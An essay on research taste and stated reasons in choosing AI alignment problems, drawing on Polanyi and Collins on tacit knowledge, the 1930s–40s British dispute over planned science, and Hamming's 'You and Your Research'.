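# Research Taste and Stated Reasons in Choosing AI Alignment Problems

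## Research taste, tacit knowledge and theories of impact

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is small and has many possible lines of work, so anyone who chooses one leaves several others understaffed. Some researchers do mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by its internal computations. Others do agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoning, or study how training shapes what a model learns. Surveys such as the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* try to track the full range of this work.

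It is easy to choose the wrong problem, because nobody can test directly whether a result will matter. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and success on today's models is only indirect evidence about them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting, perhaps because the inputs have changed or human oversight has failed. Similarly, a safety technique can work on the model in the lab and fail on its successor, and its inventors may not find out for years.

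Strong researchers often say they pick problems by a judgment they cannot fully put into words. How far is that true? Should others trust alignment researchers to choose that way, or ask them to state and defend their reasons?

### Research taste

This judgment is usually called research taste. *Research Taste*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". This definition assumes both that taste is an intuition and that it succeeds. A safer definition is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, above all which problem to work on, whether or not that judgment is good.

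Strategic taste is judgment about which problem to choose, and tactical taste is judgment about which experiment to run next once the problem is settled. Tactical taste is much easier to measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight machine-learning problems, each with a numerical score. Human experts and AI models proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. A person or model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing time counts as having twice the taste. On that measure, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, achieved 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately built tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify.

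Strategic taste has no such score, so testing it requires a stand-in for the right answer. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that taste matters most when someone must choose a direction before any verifiable objective exists. They compare AI models' choices with the future work that human authors proposed, without assuming the authors were right. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents write proposals from the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark compares these with what the same research community published in 2026. This comparison is reasonable, but alignment researchers have to worry that a whole community can be wrong together.

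### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses without being able to state it fully. Native English speakers say "a big old house" rather than "an old big house" and can correct a non-native speaker who gets the order wrong, yet most could not give the rule. If strategic taste is tacit knowledge, an experienced researcher can similarly sense that something is wrong with a proposal, and be right more often than chance, without having a rule in mind.

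The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge", and the sociologist Harry Collins later studied it in laboratories. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

Collins's case concerns the quality factor of sapphire, which measures how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow had got much past 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow team came away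 convinced because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. They stayed convinced through three weeks of failure with a sample that the Russian visitor later told them had never been as good as he had said. In June 1999, after another week working together, they measured a value above 100 million.

Defenders of taste could hardly ask for a better case. The skill was real although nobody had managed to write it down, and people who worked beside the person who had it recognised it before they had any good results to go on. But the physicists' trust looks wise because of the reading that finally came in June 1999, which could have come out low. A researcher choosing an alignment problem cannot count on getting a comparable test of their judgement.

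### What "I cannot state my reasons" may mean

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could in principle be described if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there, as they do the rules of a language or how to ride a bicycle through traffic. Choosing a research problem doesn't depend on bodily skill, so the somatic kind isn't relevant here. Even with only the other two kinds, a researcher may mean three quite different things by tacit knowledge.

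*Nobody has spelled the reasons out yet.* The researcher has never noticed what she attends to, or nobody has asked her the right question. Such knowledge can be surprisingly easy to recover. *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes a study in which Henry and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them while playing back the recording. Most of their comments were about things they had failed to notice at the time. The result is suggestive, but interviews are bound to favour this kind of knowledge because they can only collect what people can say.

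*Some judgments rest on too many cases to explain quickly.* A researcher may have watched a hundred projects fail for different reasons, and a new proposal reminds her of a dozen of them. She could describe them all if she had a month and someone willing to listen. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of the 2010 book, classes this as relational knowledge and adds that people who study expert decision-making often need weeks or months to draw out what an expert knows. The obstacle is time, and whether the explanation is worth it depends on what is at stake in the choice.

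Some research taste may be impossible to put into words, which would make it what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. A sense of which problems are ripe might come only from years inside a research community, much as a sense of which jokes are acceptable comes from living among the people who tell them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

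Collins counts a skill as explicit, in one sense, once a machine can reproduce it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that a robot's ability to ride a bicycle changes nothing about what a human cyclist knows. Thornton's position is stronger where the issue is accountability, because a colleague who asks for reasons wants a statement to examine. Language models now write fluent English, so machines can reproduce a large piece of collective knowledge, but native speakers are no better at stating the rules than they were before.

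A researcher probably would not know which of the three applies to her. Collins remarks that all the kinds of tacit knowledge look and feel the same to the person who has them. A researcher's sincere report that she cannot explain a choice is therefore poor evidence that nobody could draw the explanation out of her, and the only way to find out is to try.

A researcher who cannot explain a preference may also have no knowledge behind it. Thornton discusses another of Collins's cases, in which early builders of a new type of laser got working machines because they copied designs with a short top lead, without realising that the lead's inductance mattered. Collins offers this as an example of tacit knowledge. Thornton replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, which was short because the previous one was short. A researcher can inherit a preference from a supervisor in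 the same way. It would presumably feel like taste to her, and it may serve her well until the field changes.

### Theories of impact

When people in alignment ask for reasons, they often ask for a theory of impact, a stated chain of steps from a research result to a lower risk from AI. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to build a detector for models that hide their goals. The numbers below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

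| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The project produces a detector that works on today's models | 0.5 |
| The detector still works on far more capable models | 0.2 |
| Developers of those models use it and act on its warnings | 0.4 |

The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total. Adding a fixed amount to one of them raises the total most when that number is the smallest. For example, adding 0.1 to the first step raises the total to 4.8%, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 6%.

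Writing the chain down helps most when two people disagree. Without it, they may know only that one of them finds the project exciting and the other doesn't. If one gives the second step a probability of 0.05 and the other gives it 0.5, and they agree about the rest, their totals are 1% and 10%. They can then see that they disagree about whether detectors carry over to stronger models, which they can investigate.

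The weakness of this method is that changing one uncertain estimate can reverse the ranking. A rival project in agent foundations might have a 0.1 chance of working mathematically, a 0.6 chance of then applying to future systems, and a 0.5 chance of then being used. Its score is 3%, which is lower than the detector's. But if the detector's second step is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the detector's score falls to 2% and the rival ranks higher. Few people could confidently defend 0.2 over 0.1 for that step, and whoever picks the number is relying on taste. A single chain also leaves out other ways the work might pay off, such as an unexpected discovery, and it estimates only the chance of an effect, not its size.

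One commenter on *Defining alignment research*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their work. That sounds right, but a researcher with excellent motives can still be working on a project whose second step has almost no chance of succeeding.

### Four demands

Asking researchers to justify their choice of problem can mean several different things, and when people argue about it, often one side is defending one demand while the other is criticizing another.

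The mildest requirement is that researchers should *have* reasons. The detector researcher meets it if she would drop the project on learning that such detectors fail on larger models, whether or not she has ever said so. Someone who would continue anyway does not meet it, even if she can argue well for the project.

Asking a researcher to state her reasons for choosing a problem demands more than asking her to choose well. She has to give reasons in words that another person can check, and if her taste is wholly inexpressible, she will fail even though she chose well. She could still wait to state her reasons until she writes the introduction to the finished paper, when she knows the result and can fit the story to it.

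Asking for the statement before the work starts removes that option. But she then has to give it when she knows least about the problem, which is a real drawback in exploratory work.

Finally, a researcher may want to let others use what she wrote to decide whether she should pursue a problem, which gives a manager or grant panel the power to say no. Much of the resentment of written justification makes most sense as resentment of this power, but she can write down her reasons without granting it. She could write a dated page with the chain and the probabilities, leave it where her colleagues can read it, and start on Monday whatever they think. In two years, anyone could compare the page with what happened.

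### Two claims

The dispute rests on two claims. The first is a factual claim that good researchers choose their problems largely by a judgment they cannot fully state, and choose better that way than they would by following reasons they could write down. The second is a claim about accountability, that alignment researchers should be free to choose on that judgment without having to state and defend their reasons to anyone.

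A person can accept that tacit taste exists without accepting that it excuses researchers from explaining their choices. Imagine a funder who is quite sure that the best researchers rely on tacit taste. Ten applicants each tell her, sincerely, that they have it. She has not worked with any of them, and no upcoming measurement will show her which ones are right. She asks all ten for a theory of impact. She accepts that she may turn away someone brilliant who writes badly, because she also expects to catch a few theories with a faulty step, and because the people who would suffer from a wasted decade of alignment research mostly have no part in the decision. This is consistent with her belief in taste. To change her mind, a defender of taste would have to show something more, such as that she can identify the good judges without hearing their reasons, or that having to explain themselves impairs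 their judgment.

Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, partly agrees with her in *Research Taste Exercises*. Olah treats taste as real and worth training, but the exercises ask researchers to articulate where they disagree with their community's taste, name the goals behind their own taste, and check whether their problems serve those goals. Olah also warns that many researchers arrive at a problem more by circumstance than by decision and then get too attached to it. The exercises are for the researcher's own benefit, though, and don't give any panel a veto.

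The opposite combination is just as consistent. Someone might think that any competent researcher could explain the reasons behind her taste if she had a month to write them out, but that she should spend the month on research instead.

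## Polanyi's argument and the dispute over planned science

Michael Polanyi thought that scientists recognise good problems by tacit judgment, and that nobody should direct their choice. He worked out much of this view during a political dispute in the 1930s and 1940s, when many prominent British scientists wanted to plan research for the public good. Polanyi, who had moved from Berlin to Manchester in 1933, was one of their main opponents. He saw his theory of knowledge and his politics as one position, but it is fairly easy to accept either without the other, and they bear on alignment research in different ways.

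### How to look for something unknown

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a puzzle about inquiry. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve. If you don't know, you cannot expect to find it. Polanyi took up the puzzle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in a passage that Rekveld, in *more Meno*, reproduces. The argument is short:

1. If people could clearly state everything they know, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution.
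2. People do recognise problems, and they solve them.
3. So people know some things that they cannot state.

Polanyi held that a scientist starts with an inkling that some scattered facts are connected in a way nobody has yet understood, and that the problem is good if the inkling is true.

The first step is the weak one. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (2022) argues that the puzzle can be solved without appealing to tacit knowledge. Polanyi's own example of a crossword illustrates this. The solver wants a word of a certain length for something badly needed in the Sahara, and she can state what would count as an answer without knowing the answer. Many research problems are like this, including how to build a detector for AI models that hide their goals.

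Unlike a crossword solver, a researcher can't assume that her problem has an answer, and she also has to decide whether the answer would be worth several years of her life. Polanyi is more convincing about this choice. In *Problem Solving*, Polanyi (1957) says that a problem that is insoluble or too hard for the investigator wastes her effort and other people's money, while an easy one wastes her ability. So she has to guess how hard a problem is before anyone has solved it, compare that with what she can do, and judge whether the solution will be worth the effort and money. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) says that no rules can account for how anyone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. He still thought that investigators make these estimates fairly reliably.

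Polanyi offers little evidence that the feeling of getting closer to a discovery is reliable. The closest he comes in the 1957 essay is the example of having a name on the tip of one's tongue. People can feel that they are getting closer to the name before they have it, and they are often right. Polanyi thinks a student working on a mathematical problem has the same feeling, and that her guesses would be hopeless without it. That seems plausible, but the forgotten name exists, the teacher already has the solution, and both people soon find out whether they were right. Polanyi also remarks that a discovery, "or supposed discovery", always arrives with a conviction that it is true. If false discoveries bring the same conviction, a researcher can't use it to judge whether hers is true.

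### Attending and relying

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains why someone who judges well might be unable to say how, by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and he misses if he looks at the bat. A blind man attends to the kerb at the end of his stick while relying on the jerks of the handle against his palm. Polanyi calls knowledge of what a person attends to focal and knowledge of what they rely on subsidiary. Subsidiary knowledge is tacit to the extent that the person cannot tell what they are relying on.

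Recognition works the same way. A witness may pick a man out of an identity parade even though her description would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had slides of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice at the bedside before they can use that knowledge. Polanyi also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McLeary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when questioned.

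A researcher who dislikes a proposal may be in a similar position. While attending to the proposal, she relies on much that she is not attending to, so she answers the question "what exactly is wrong with it?" poorly. The question may still be useful. Polanyi says that focusing on the parts of a skill disrupts the performance, but also that studying the movements can help in training, and that taking a pattern apart deepens our understanding of it if we then put it back together. A batsman who can't watch his bat during the stroke can watch a film of it the next day. Similarly, a researcher could choose first and analyze the choice afterwards.

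The need for apprenticeship follows from the same theory. A teacher can give examples and instructions, but the pupil has to discover for herself how to apply them, which the teacher cannot tell her. Schmitt's *The Personal and the Paradigmatic* describes a case from physics that shows a taste in problems passing from one person to another. Heinrich Hertz learned Hermann von Helmholtz's way of working in Berlin, though nobody there had ever spelled it out. Hertz looked for new effects in the laboratory, while British physicists with similar problems solved them on paper.

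### The republic of science

Even if individual scientists have this kind of judgment, it might still be better for someone to coordinate them. Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that they coordinate themselves, and uses a jigsaw puzzle to show how.

Many helpers have to finish an enormous puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails because few of any one helper's pieces fit together. Giving each helper a full copy of the set is only a little better. The best method is to let everyone work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that each time someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. If a supervisor decided every move, the group could do no more than the supervisor could do alone.

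Polanyi calls this coordination by mutual adjustment. Scientists adjust to one another by reading published results. He treats the market, where buyers and sellers adjust through prices, as a special case of the same principle. Like a buyer, a scientist has limited means and should use them well, so she should choose a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for her. Polanyi says this will be the problem that excites her most. Excitement may well be a good guide to whether a problem suits her, but it is a much worse guide to whether anyone else needs the solution.

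The helpers also need some shared idea of what is worth doing. Polanyi gives three criteria by which scientists judge a contribution:

- **Plausibility.** In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments suggesting that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire could give it energies of up to 100 electron volts. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, did not believe them, and ignored them. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing.
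- **Scientific value.** This combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of theory, and the interest of the subject itself. Physics does well on the first two, and biology makes up for it because living things are more interesting.
- **Originality.** The measure is how much the discovery would surprise other scientists.

Plausibility and scientific value push people to conform, while originality rewards them for dissenting. Polanyi thinks science needs the tension.

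No one can apply these standards to the whole of science. But a specialist can usually judge the fields next to her own, the specialists in those fields can judge the ones beyond, and so on from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi argues that these overlapping neighbourhoods keep standards roughly the same across science. Funders who follow scientific opinion can then move money from fields that are no longer productive to fields that are growing.

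The jigsaw illustrates well how people can cooperate without a boss, but it assumes a lot. The manufacturer guarantees that the pieces make a single picture, a helper can see immediately whether a piece fits, and nobody cares which part gets finished first. If someone needed the top left corner by Friday, it would make sense for her to tell the helpers to work on it. Fehér points out in *Science and Liberalism* that even if the analogy holds, it shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, while Polanyi wants to argue that it is harmful. Fehér finds that Polanyi uses another analogy to argue for the harm, comparing science to a living organism that outsiders can easily damage.

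### Bernal's case for planning

The planners' best-known spokesman was J. D. Bernal, a Marxist who used X-rays to study the structure of crystals. His book *The Social Function of Science* came out in January 1939. Bernal (1938) had set out its main ideas a few months earlier in an essay with the same title.

Bernal starts with hunger, disease, slavery and war. He says there was no longer any technical reason for people to go hungry, and that these evils continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He adds that a serious, funded search might find the causes of some evils that look incurable, including many diseases, and that refusing to pay for it was nearly as bad as starving people.

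Bernal's best argument is that, without a plan, scientists who take no interest in the social purpose of their work leave other people to decide it. He feared that science would then become the tool of forces that would eventually destroy free inquiry too. A defender of free choice therefore has to compare planning with the influences that would shape research in its absence, rather than with perfect independence, which researchers rarely have.

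He also complained that people put discoveries down to genius, "which it would be impious to attempt to explain", and that there was no science of science. His complaint applies well to research taste, because if nobody examines the most important decision in research, it is hard to see how anybody would learn to make it better.

Bernal thought science could be planned without giving scientists orders. He says that they collaborate willingly because each depends on the others, and that advice guides them. The excerpts in *Literature/1939/Bernal* show that he kept the passage about willing collaboration in his book, *The Social Function of Science*. Many of his practical complaints were not especially Marxist. A 1939 review with the same title as the book listed several, such as promoting scientists for the quantity of their publications over the quality, and neglecting subjects on the border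 between two sciences. The reviewer saw no need to discuss them because every scientific worker already knew about them.

Supporters of planned science could then point to the war as an example. According to Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025), Bernal moved easily from X-ray patterns to modelling bomb blasts and the damage they did during the Blitz. A book review on the site Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy adds that J. G. Crowther's official history strongly emphasizes Bernal's part in planning the D-Day landings. In January 1943 Bernal told a packed conference of the Association of Scientific Workers in London that scientists had learned during the war, for the first time, how to work rapidly and effectively. The Spectator (1949) reviewed a later book in which he still argued that modern research could be free and efficient only under some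 degree of central but democratic planning.

This is strong evidence that directed research can work, and the atomic bomb soon made it stronger. But the wartime teams were doing a particular kind of research. They had definite questions, could often find out quickly whether an answer worked, and drew on basic science that nobody had planned for the purpose. The zoologist John Baker, in Dale, Fisher and Baker (1949), *Papers on the Soviet Genetics Controversy*, points out that Ernest Rutherford, whose study of the atom did more than anyone's to make the bomb possible, thought it absurd that people would ever get useful energy from it. A board looking for new sources of energy would have had no reason to fund Rutherford's research.

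### The Society for Freedom in Science

Polanyi had worried about planning since at least 1935, when he visited Moscow. Fehér recounts that the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told him there that the distinction between pure and applied science was a product of conflicts within capitalist society. In 1939 Polanyi and Baker each published an attack on Bernal's book without knowing of the other's. Baker wrote to 49 scientists in 1940 to propose an organisation, and early the next year he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its principles.

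According to a pamphlet by the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), the journal *Nature* refused to print the Society's statement of aims, and only two speakers at a large congress on science and society in September 1941 went against the trend. In December 1945, a similar meeting heard the Society's views almost without objection. Its arguments had not become any better or worse in the meantime. The pamphlet is partisan, but in it the Society acknowledges that one reason for the change was that the British public had turned against communism.

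The Society's demands were narrower than its name suggests. It asked that university scientists be free to choose problems within their subjects and to work alone or together. It called controlled teamwork "essential for some problems" and didn't object to a university advertising a place on a team with a fixed task, but it opposed making membership of such a team the usual condition of a university job.

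### Lysenko

The Society's most powerful example was Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and won Stalin's support. Dale and colleagues described the British view of the affair. In 1942 the Royal Society elected the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov a foreign member. It did not learn until 1945 that he had lost his post and died sometime between 1941 and 1943. It repeatedly asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences when and where he had died, but got no reply. In August 1948 the Academy issued decrees against genetics, and that November Henry Dale, a former president of the Royal Society, resigned his honorary membership of the Academy in protest.

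In the same pamphlet, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher examined Lysenko's claim that he had changed the heredity of a tomato variety by grafting. Tomatoes are easy to graft, so anyone could have checked this within a year, but it did not occur to Lysenko to suggest that his audience try, and he relied on threats instead.

The Lysenko affair shows what can happen when a government decides which scientific theory is true and removes the people who disagree. Bernal's argument in 1938, however, was about which questions society should have its scientists work on, and a government can fund research on wheat yields without taking a position on how heredity works. The Society thought that choosing the questions leads to choosing the theories, because politicians cannot judge science and end up promoting whoever is best at pleasing them. This did happen in the Soviet Union, and Bernal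 himself defended Lysenko, which weakens the case for planning. But Dale's letter also includes a fact that counts against the Society's argument. Vavilov had built up Soviet genetics with Lenin's encouragement, and his work was reputed to have greatly benefited Soviet farming, so for some years at least the state had backed good science for a practical purpose.

Soviet science also had successes. According to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Polanyi explained them by saying that the detailed plans stayed on paper and that most Soviet mathematicians, physicists and chemists kept working to the same standards as their Western colleagues. Hartl objects that this only restates Polanyi's theory, and the objection is fair. Polanyi may have been right about the plans, but if every Soviet success counts as a result of freedom and every failure as a result of planning, the Soviet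 record cannot test the theory.

### The broadcast of January 1945

Polanyi's two favourite pieces of evidence came from his own experience, and *The Republic of Science* describes both. One dates from January 1945, when he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on the *Brains Trust*, a BBC discussion programme. Someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither man could think of one. A few months later the atomic bomb exploded, and Einstein's equation E = mc² appeared on the cover of *Time*. Polanyi concludes that if two well-informed people could not foresee this application forty years after the theory appeared, Einstein could not have had it in mind when he began.

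But the bomb was hardly an application of relativity. MathPages quotes Robert Serber, a physicist who worked on it, as saying that the theory of fission does not require relativity, because relativistic effects are too small to matter much. The historian's blog Nuclear Secrecy likewise calls relativity pretty irrelevant to making bombs. E = mc² does describe the energy the bomb released, but it applies equally well to the energy from burning coal. So Polanyi and Russell gave a better answer on the radio than Polanyi later believed.

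Even if relativity had been essential to the bomb, the story would not show that nobody could foresee it. Thousands of people were secretly building one in January 1945, so two outsiders' failure to guess would show only that the secret was well kept.

Polanyi's conclusion about Einstein holds even without the example. A young physicist puzzling over light in the 1890s could not have chosen the problem for its technical uses, because many other discoveries had to be made before it had any. Baker's remark about Rutherford supports the point better than the broadcast, because Rutherford was the leading expert on the atom and still guessed wrong about its uses.

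This unpredictability is as much a problem for anyone who claims a taste for useful research as it is for planners. If nobody can tell which work will matter in practice, an experienced scientist's hunch about it is no better than a committee's. Polanyi's position is consistent with this, because he defended scientists' judgment of scientific merit, and his three criteria for merit do not include usefulness.

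### The Royal Society's survey of neglected subjects

In the summer of 1945, Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to help it ensure that science developed in a balanced way. A memorandum signed by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin expressed concern that universities were filling posts according to fashion and that important subjects were losing out. The Royal Society asked its committees for lists of neglected subjects.

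Polanyi thought the exercise pointless at best. He believed universities should appoint the most eminent candidate they could get, whatever the subject. His example was the Manchester chair of physics, which had gone in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, each a rare subject at the time. He helped to compile the list for chemistry all the same, but found the result vague and trivial, and told the chairman that he would not support it at his own university. Darwin called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Royal Society sent universities a letter that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, and as far as Polanyi could tell nothing came of it. The committees had recommended, among other things, a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of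 physical chemistry, ever mentioned it to him.

Polanyi draws a larger conclusion than the episode supports. He compares it to the impossibility principles of physics, and says the Royal Society had demonstrated that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. The episode showed only that universities may ignore a letter from a committee without money or power. Nobody tried the recommendations, so nobody found out whether they were good. The main account of the failure also comes from a participant who had opposed the survey from the start.

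The committees included people who knew their subjects as well as anyone in the country, yet their list of neglected subjects disappointed even the man who had asked for it. That should lower anyone's hopes for this kind of exercise. But Polanyi's alternative doesn't resolve Darwin's worry about neglected subjects. Appointing the most eminent candidate favours subjects that already have eminent people. A neglected subject will have few of them, and a subject that nobody has started yet will have none.

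### The theory of knowledge and the politics

Hartl explains how Polanyi connected his two main ideas. Polanyi argued that nobody can direct science from the centre, because planning works for tasks that people can reduce to strict rules, and scientists judge merit by tacit standards that can't be reduced that way.

The last step doesn't follow. If scientific judgment is tacit, nobody can plan science from a rulebook, but a director who is an experienced scientist could still use her own tacit judgment to direct other people, as the master does with the apprentice. The supervisor in the jigsaw example fails because one person can't keep track of the whole puzzle, and that would be true even if every helper could fully explain every move. Polanyi's argument about what people can say is therefore independent of his argument about how much one person can know.

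Other critics have found inconsistencies in Polanyi's politics. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, argues that Polanyi never reconciled his picture of science as a traditional community with his picture of it as a marketplace. Novices in the community must submit to their elders' standards, while nobody in a market has to submit to anyone's taste. Thorpe thinks the combination was believable only in particular conditions, such as the surviving habits of social deference in postwar Britain. Hartl adds that Polanyi wanted the state to pay for science without influencing it, which weakens the comparison with a free market and assumes an unusually accommodating state.

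The historian Mary Jo Nye, whose book on Polanyi is reviewed by Schmitt, found that sociologists later borrowed his arguments for scientific self-government to explain scientific knowledge in purely social terms. The arguments lend themselves to this because, if good science is whatever meets a community's unwritten standards, an outsider may well ask how the community came by those standards and whom they suit. Polanyi answered that the standards bring scientists into contact with reality. He may have been right, but a community can't establish this by relying on its own taste.

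### The limits Polanyi set

Scientists in Polanyi's account have no boss, but they constantly answer to one another. In *The Republic of Science*, other scientists decide who gets a post, what journals print and which subjects deserve money. People who cite Polanyi in defence of following a hunch tend to leave out this concession. His argument doesn't support a researcher who asks colleagues to trust her taste but won't let them judge her work.

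He also accepted that scientific opinion sometimes mistakenly suppresses original work for a time. He thought keeping out cranks was worth this harm. Other scientists had rejected his own theory of adsorption (the way gases stick to surfaces), which later turned out to be true. Hartl quotes his comment that he "did not complain about this mistaken exercise of authority".

Polanyi's argument also covers only part of science. He sets aside the vast amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories, and says that in an emergency all scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest. He knew the industrial side well. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, describes his contributions to industrial patents, including one for the krypton lamp, which he left out when he applied to Manchester. Fehér explains that Polanyi could set such work aside because outside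 direction does it no harm. In Polanyi's view, pure science unfolds from its own principles in directions nobody can predict, while applied science serves a purpose that comes from outside. The candle, the gas burner and the electric bulb, for example, share the aim of better light but have almost no principles in common.

### Whether the argument covers alignment research

By this test most alignment research is applied science. Its purpose comes from outside the research, and a beautiful result that didn't serve that purpose would be disappointing. Much of the work also takes place in companies, whose laboratories Polanyi excluded from his argument. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is close could add that this is an emergency. For all these reasons Polanyi's argument against directing research does not apply, and someone who wants to tell alignment researchers what to work on could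 quote him in support.

Some of the field is harder to classify. A researcher in agent foundations may say that nobody yet understands goal-directed reasoning well enough to know what a solution would look like, and that demanding practical relevance at every step would prevent the discoveries a solution depends on. That is very close to Polanyi's argument about Einstein, and it has some force. But Polanyi defends research whose benefits are, in his words, "incidental and hence doubly unpredictable". A researcher who relies on that defense can still say that her problem is deep, but she gives up the claim that her taste tells her it will make AI safer.

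Polanyi's theory of knowledge applies more widely than his politics. In the 1957 essay he explicitly includes technology, and says that the powers of anticipation that guide discovery are much the same there as in natural science and mathematics. So an alignment researcher with the right sort of practice may well have a tacit sense of which problems are ripe, but Polanyi does not say in the essay that this entitles her to keep her reasons to herself.

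Mutual adjustment also depends on conditions that alignment only partly meets. The helpers have to see the puzzle and be able to tell when a piece fits. Companies don't publish everything, so helpers see only part of the puzzle. Judging fit is also harder. Polanyi's scientists could leave their reasons unstated because their colleagues would soon have a result to respond to. In alignment, the result that matters may be years away, so for now a researcher's colleagues have little to adjust to except her stated reasons for expecting the piece to fit.

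## How working researchers describe choosing problems

Polanyi was defending a theory when he described how scientists choose problems. Other researchers have described their own habits, often as advice to younger colleagues. Their accounts are better evidence of how much researchers can put into words than of what caused their choices, since people can be wrong about their own motives.

### Hamming and the chemists

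The most famous of these accounts is *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk given that March about why so few scientists do significant work. Hamming was a mathematician known for error-correcting codes who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs. He had seen Feynman and Fermi up close at Los Alamos and envied them, so he started reading biographies and asking scientists how they came to do what they did. He denied that significant work was all luck, partly because the same people keep doing it.

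Richard Hamming used to eat lunch with the physicists at Bell Labs, but he moved to the chemists' table when the people he wanted to hear left after a Nobel Prize and a promotion. He first asked the chemists what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Then one day he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and they didn't expect it to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find somewhere else to eat.

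That fall, one of the chemists, Dave McCall, stopped Hamming in the hall and said he had thought about the question all summer. He hadn't changed his research, but he thought the reflection had been well worthwhile. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming says he never heard anyone in science mention the other chemists, and he thinks this is because they didn't ask themselves what the important problems were.

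Hamming asked his colleagues to justify their choice of problems while they were still working on them, so people who want researchers to state their reasons can cite him in support. But the story doesn't show that the question improved anyone's choice. McCall, the one man who took it seriously, kept the problem he already had, and his promotion a few months later probably rewarded work he had done before Hamming asked. He may have been choosing well all along, using judgment that nobody had asked him to explain.

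Defenders of free choice can also cite Hamming's talk. He told scientists who wanted to do something to do it and then show the boss the result, because a boss who heard about it first could easily say no. He worried more about self-deception than accountability, and didn't mind what alibis people gave others as long as they tried to be honest with themselves. He wanted researchers to have reasons, and would embarrass them over lunch if they had none, but he didn't propose letting anyone else veto their choices.

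Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable attack on it, meaning a way to start that might work. Inventing time travel, teleportation or antigravity would have made anyone at Bell Labs rich and famous, but nobody there worked on them because nobody had an attack. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and when a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else to pursue it. A friend told him a story, which he couldn't vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley once had data that would have revealed nuclear fission but were too busy building more equipment to analyse it.

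This is awkward advice for alignment. A researcher who thinks nobody has an attack on the central problem would put it on her list and work on something else, which makes sense if she has time to wait. If she expects very powerful AI soon, she may have to spend her time looking for an attack.

Hamming also thought that creative ideas come from the subconscious. If a scientist thinks about one problem day after day, her subconscious has nothing else to work on, and she may wake up with the answer. The subconscious is solving a problem she has already chosen, so this doesn't show that tacit taste guides the choice. Hamming chose many of his own problems deliberately. For years he kept Friday afternoons for "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science. He noticed that he believed one thing was important while spending the whole week on another, and he changed what he worked on.

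One of Hamming's observations fits tacit taste better than stated reasons. He noticed that people who kept their office doors closed got more done at first, but ten years later seemed to be working on slightly the wrong problems. He suspected that interruptions bring clues about what might be important, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. A sense of direction picked up this way would be hard to write down.

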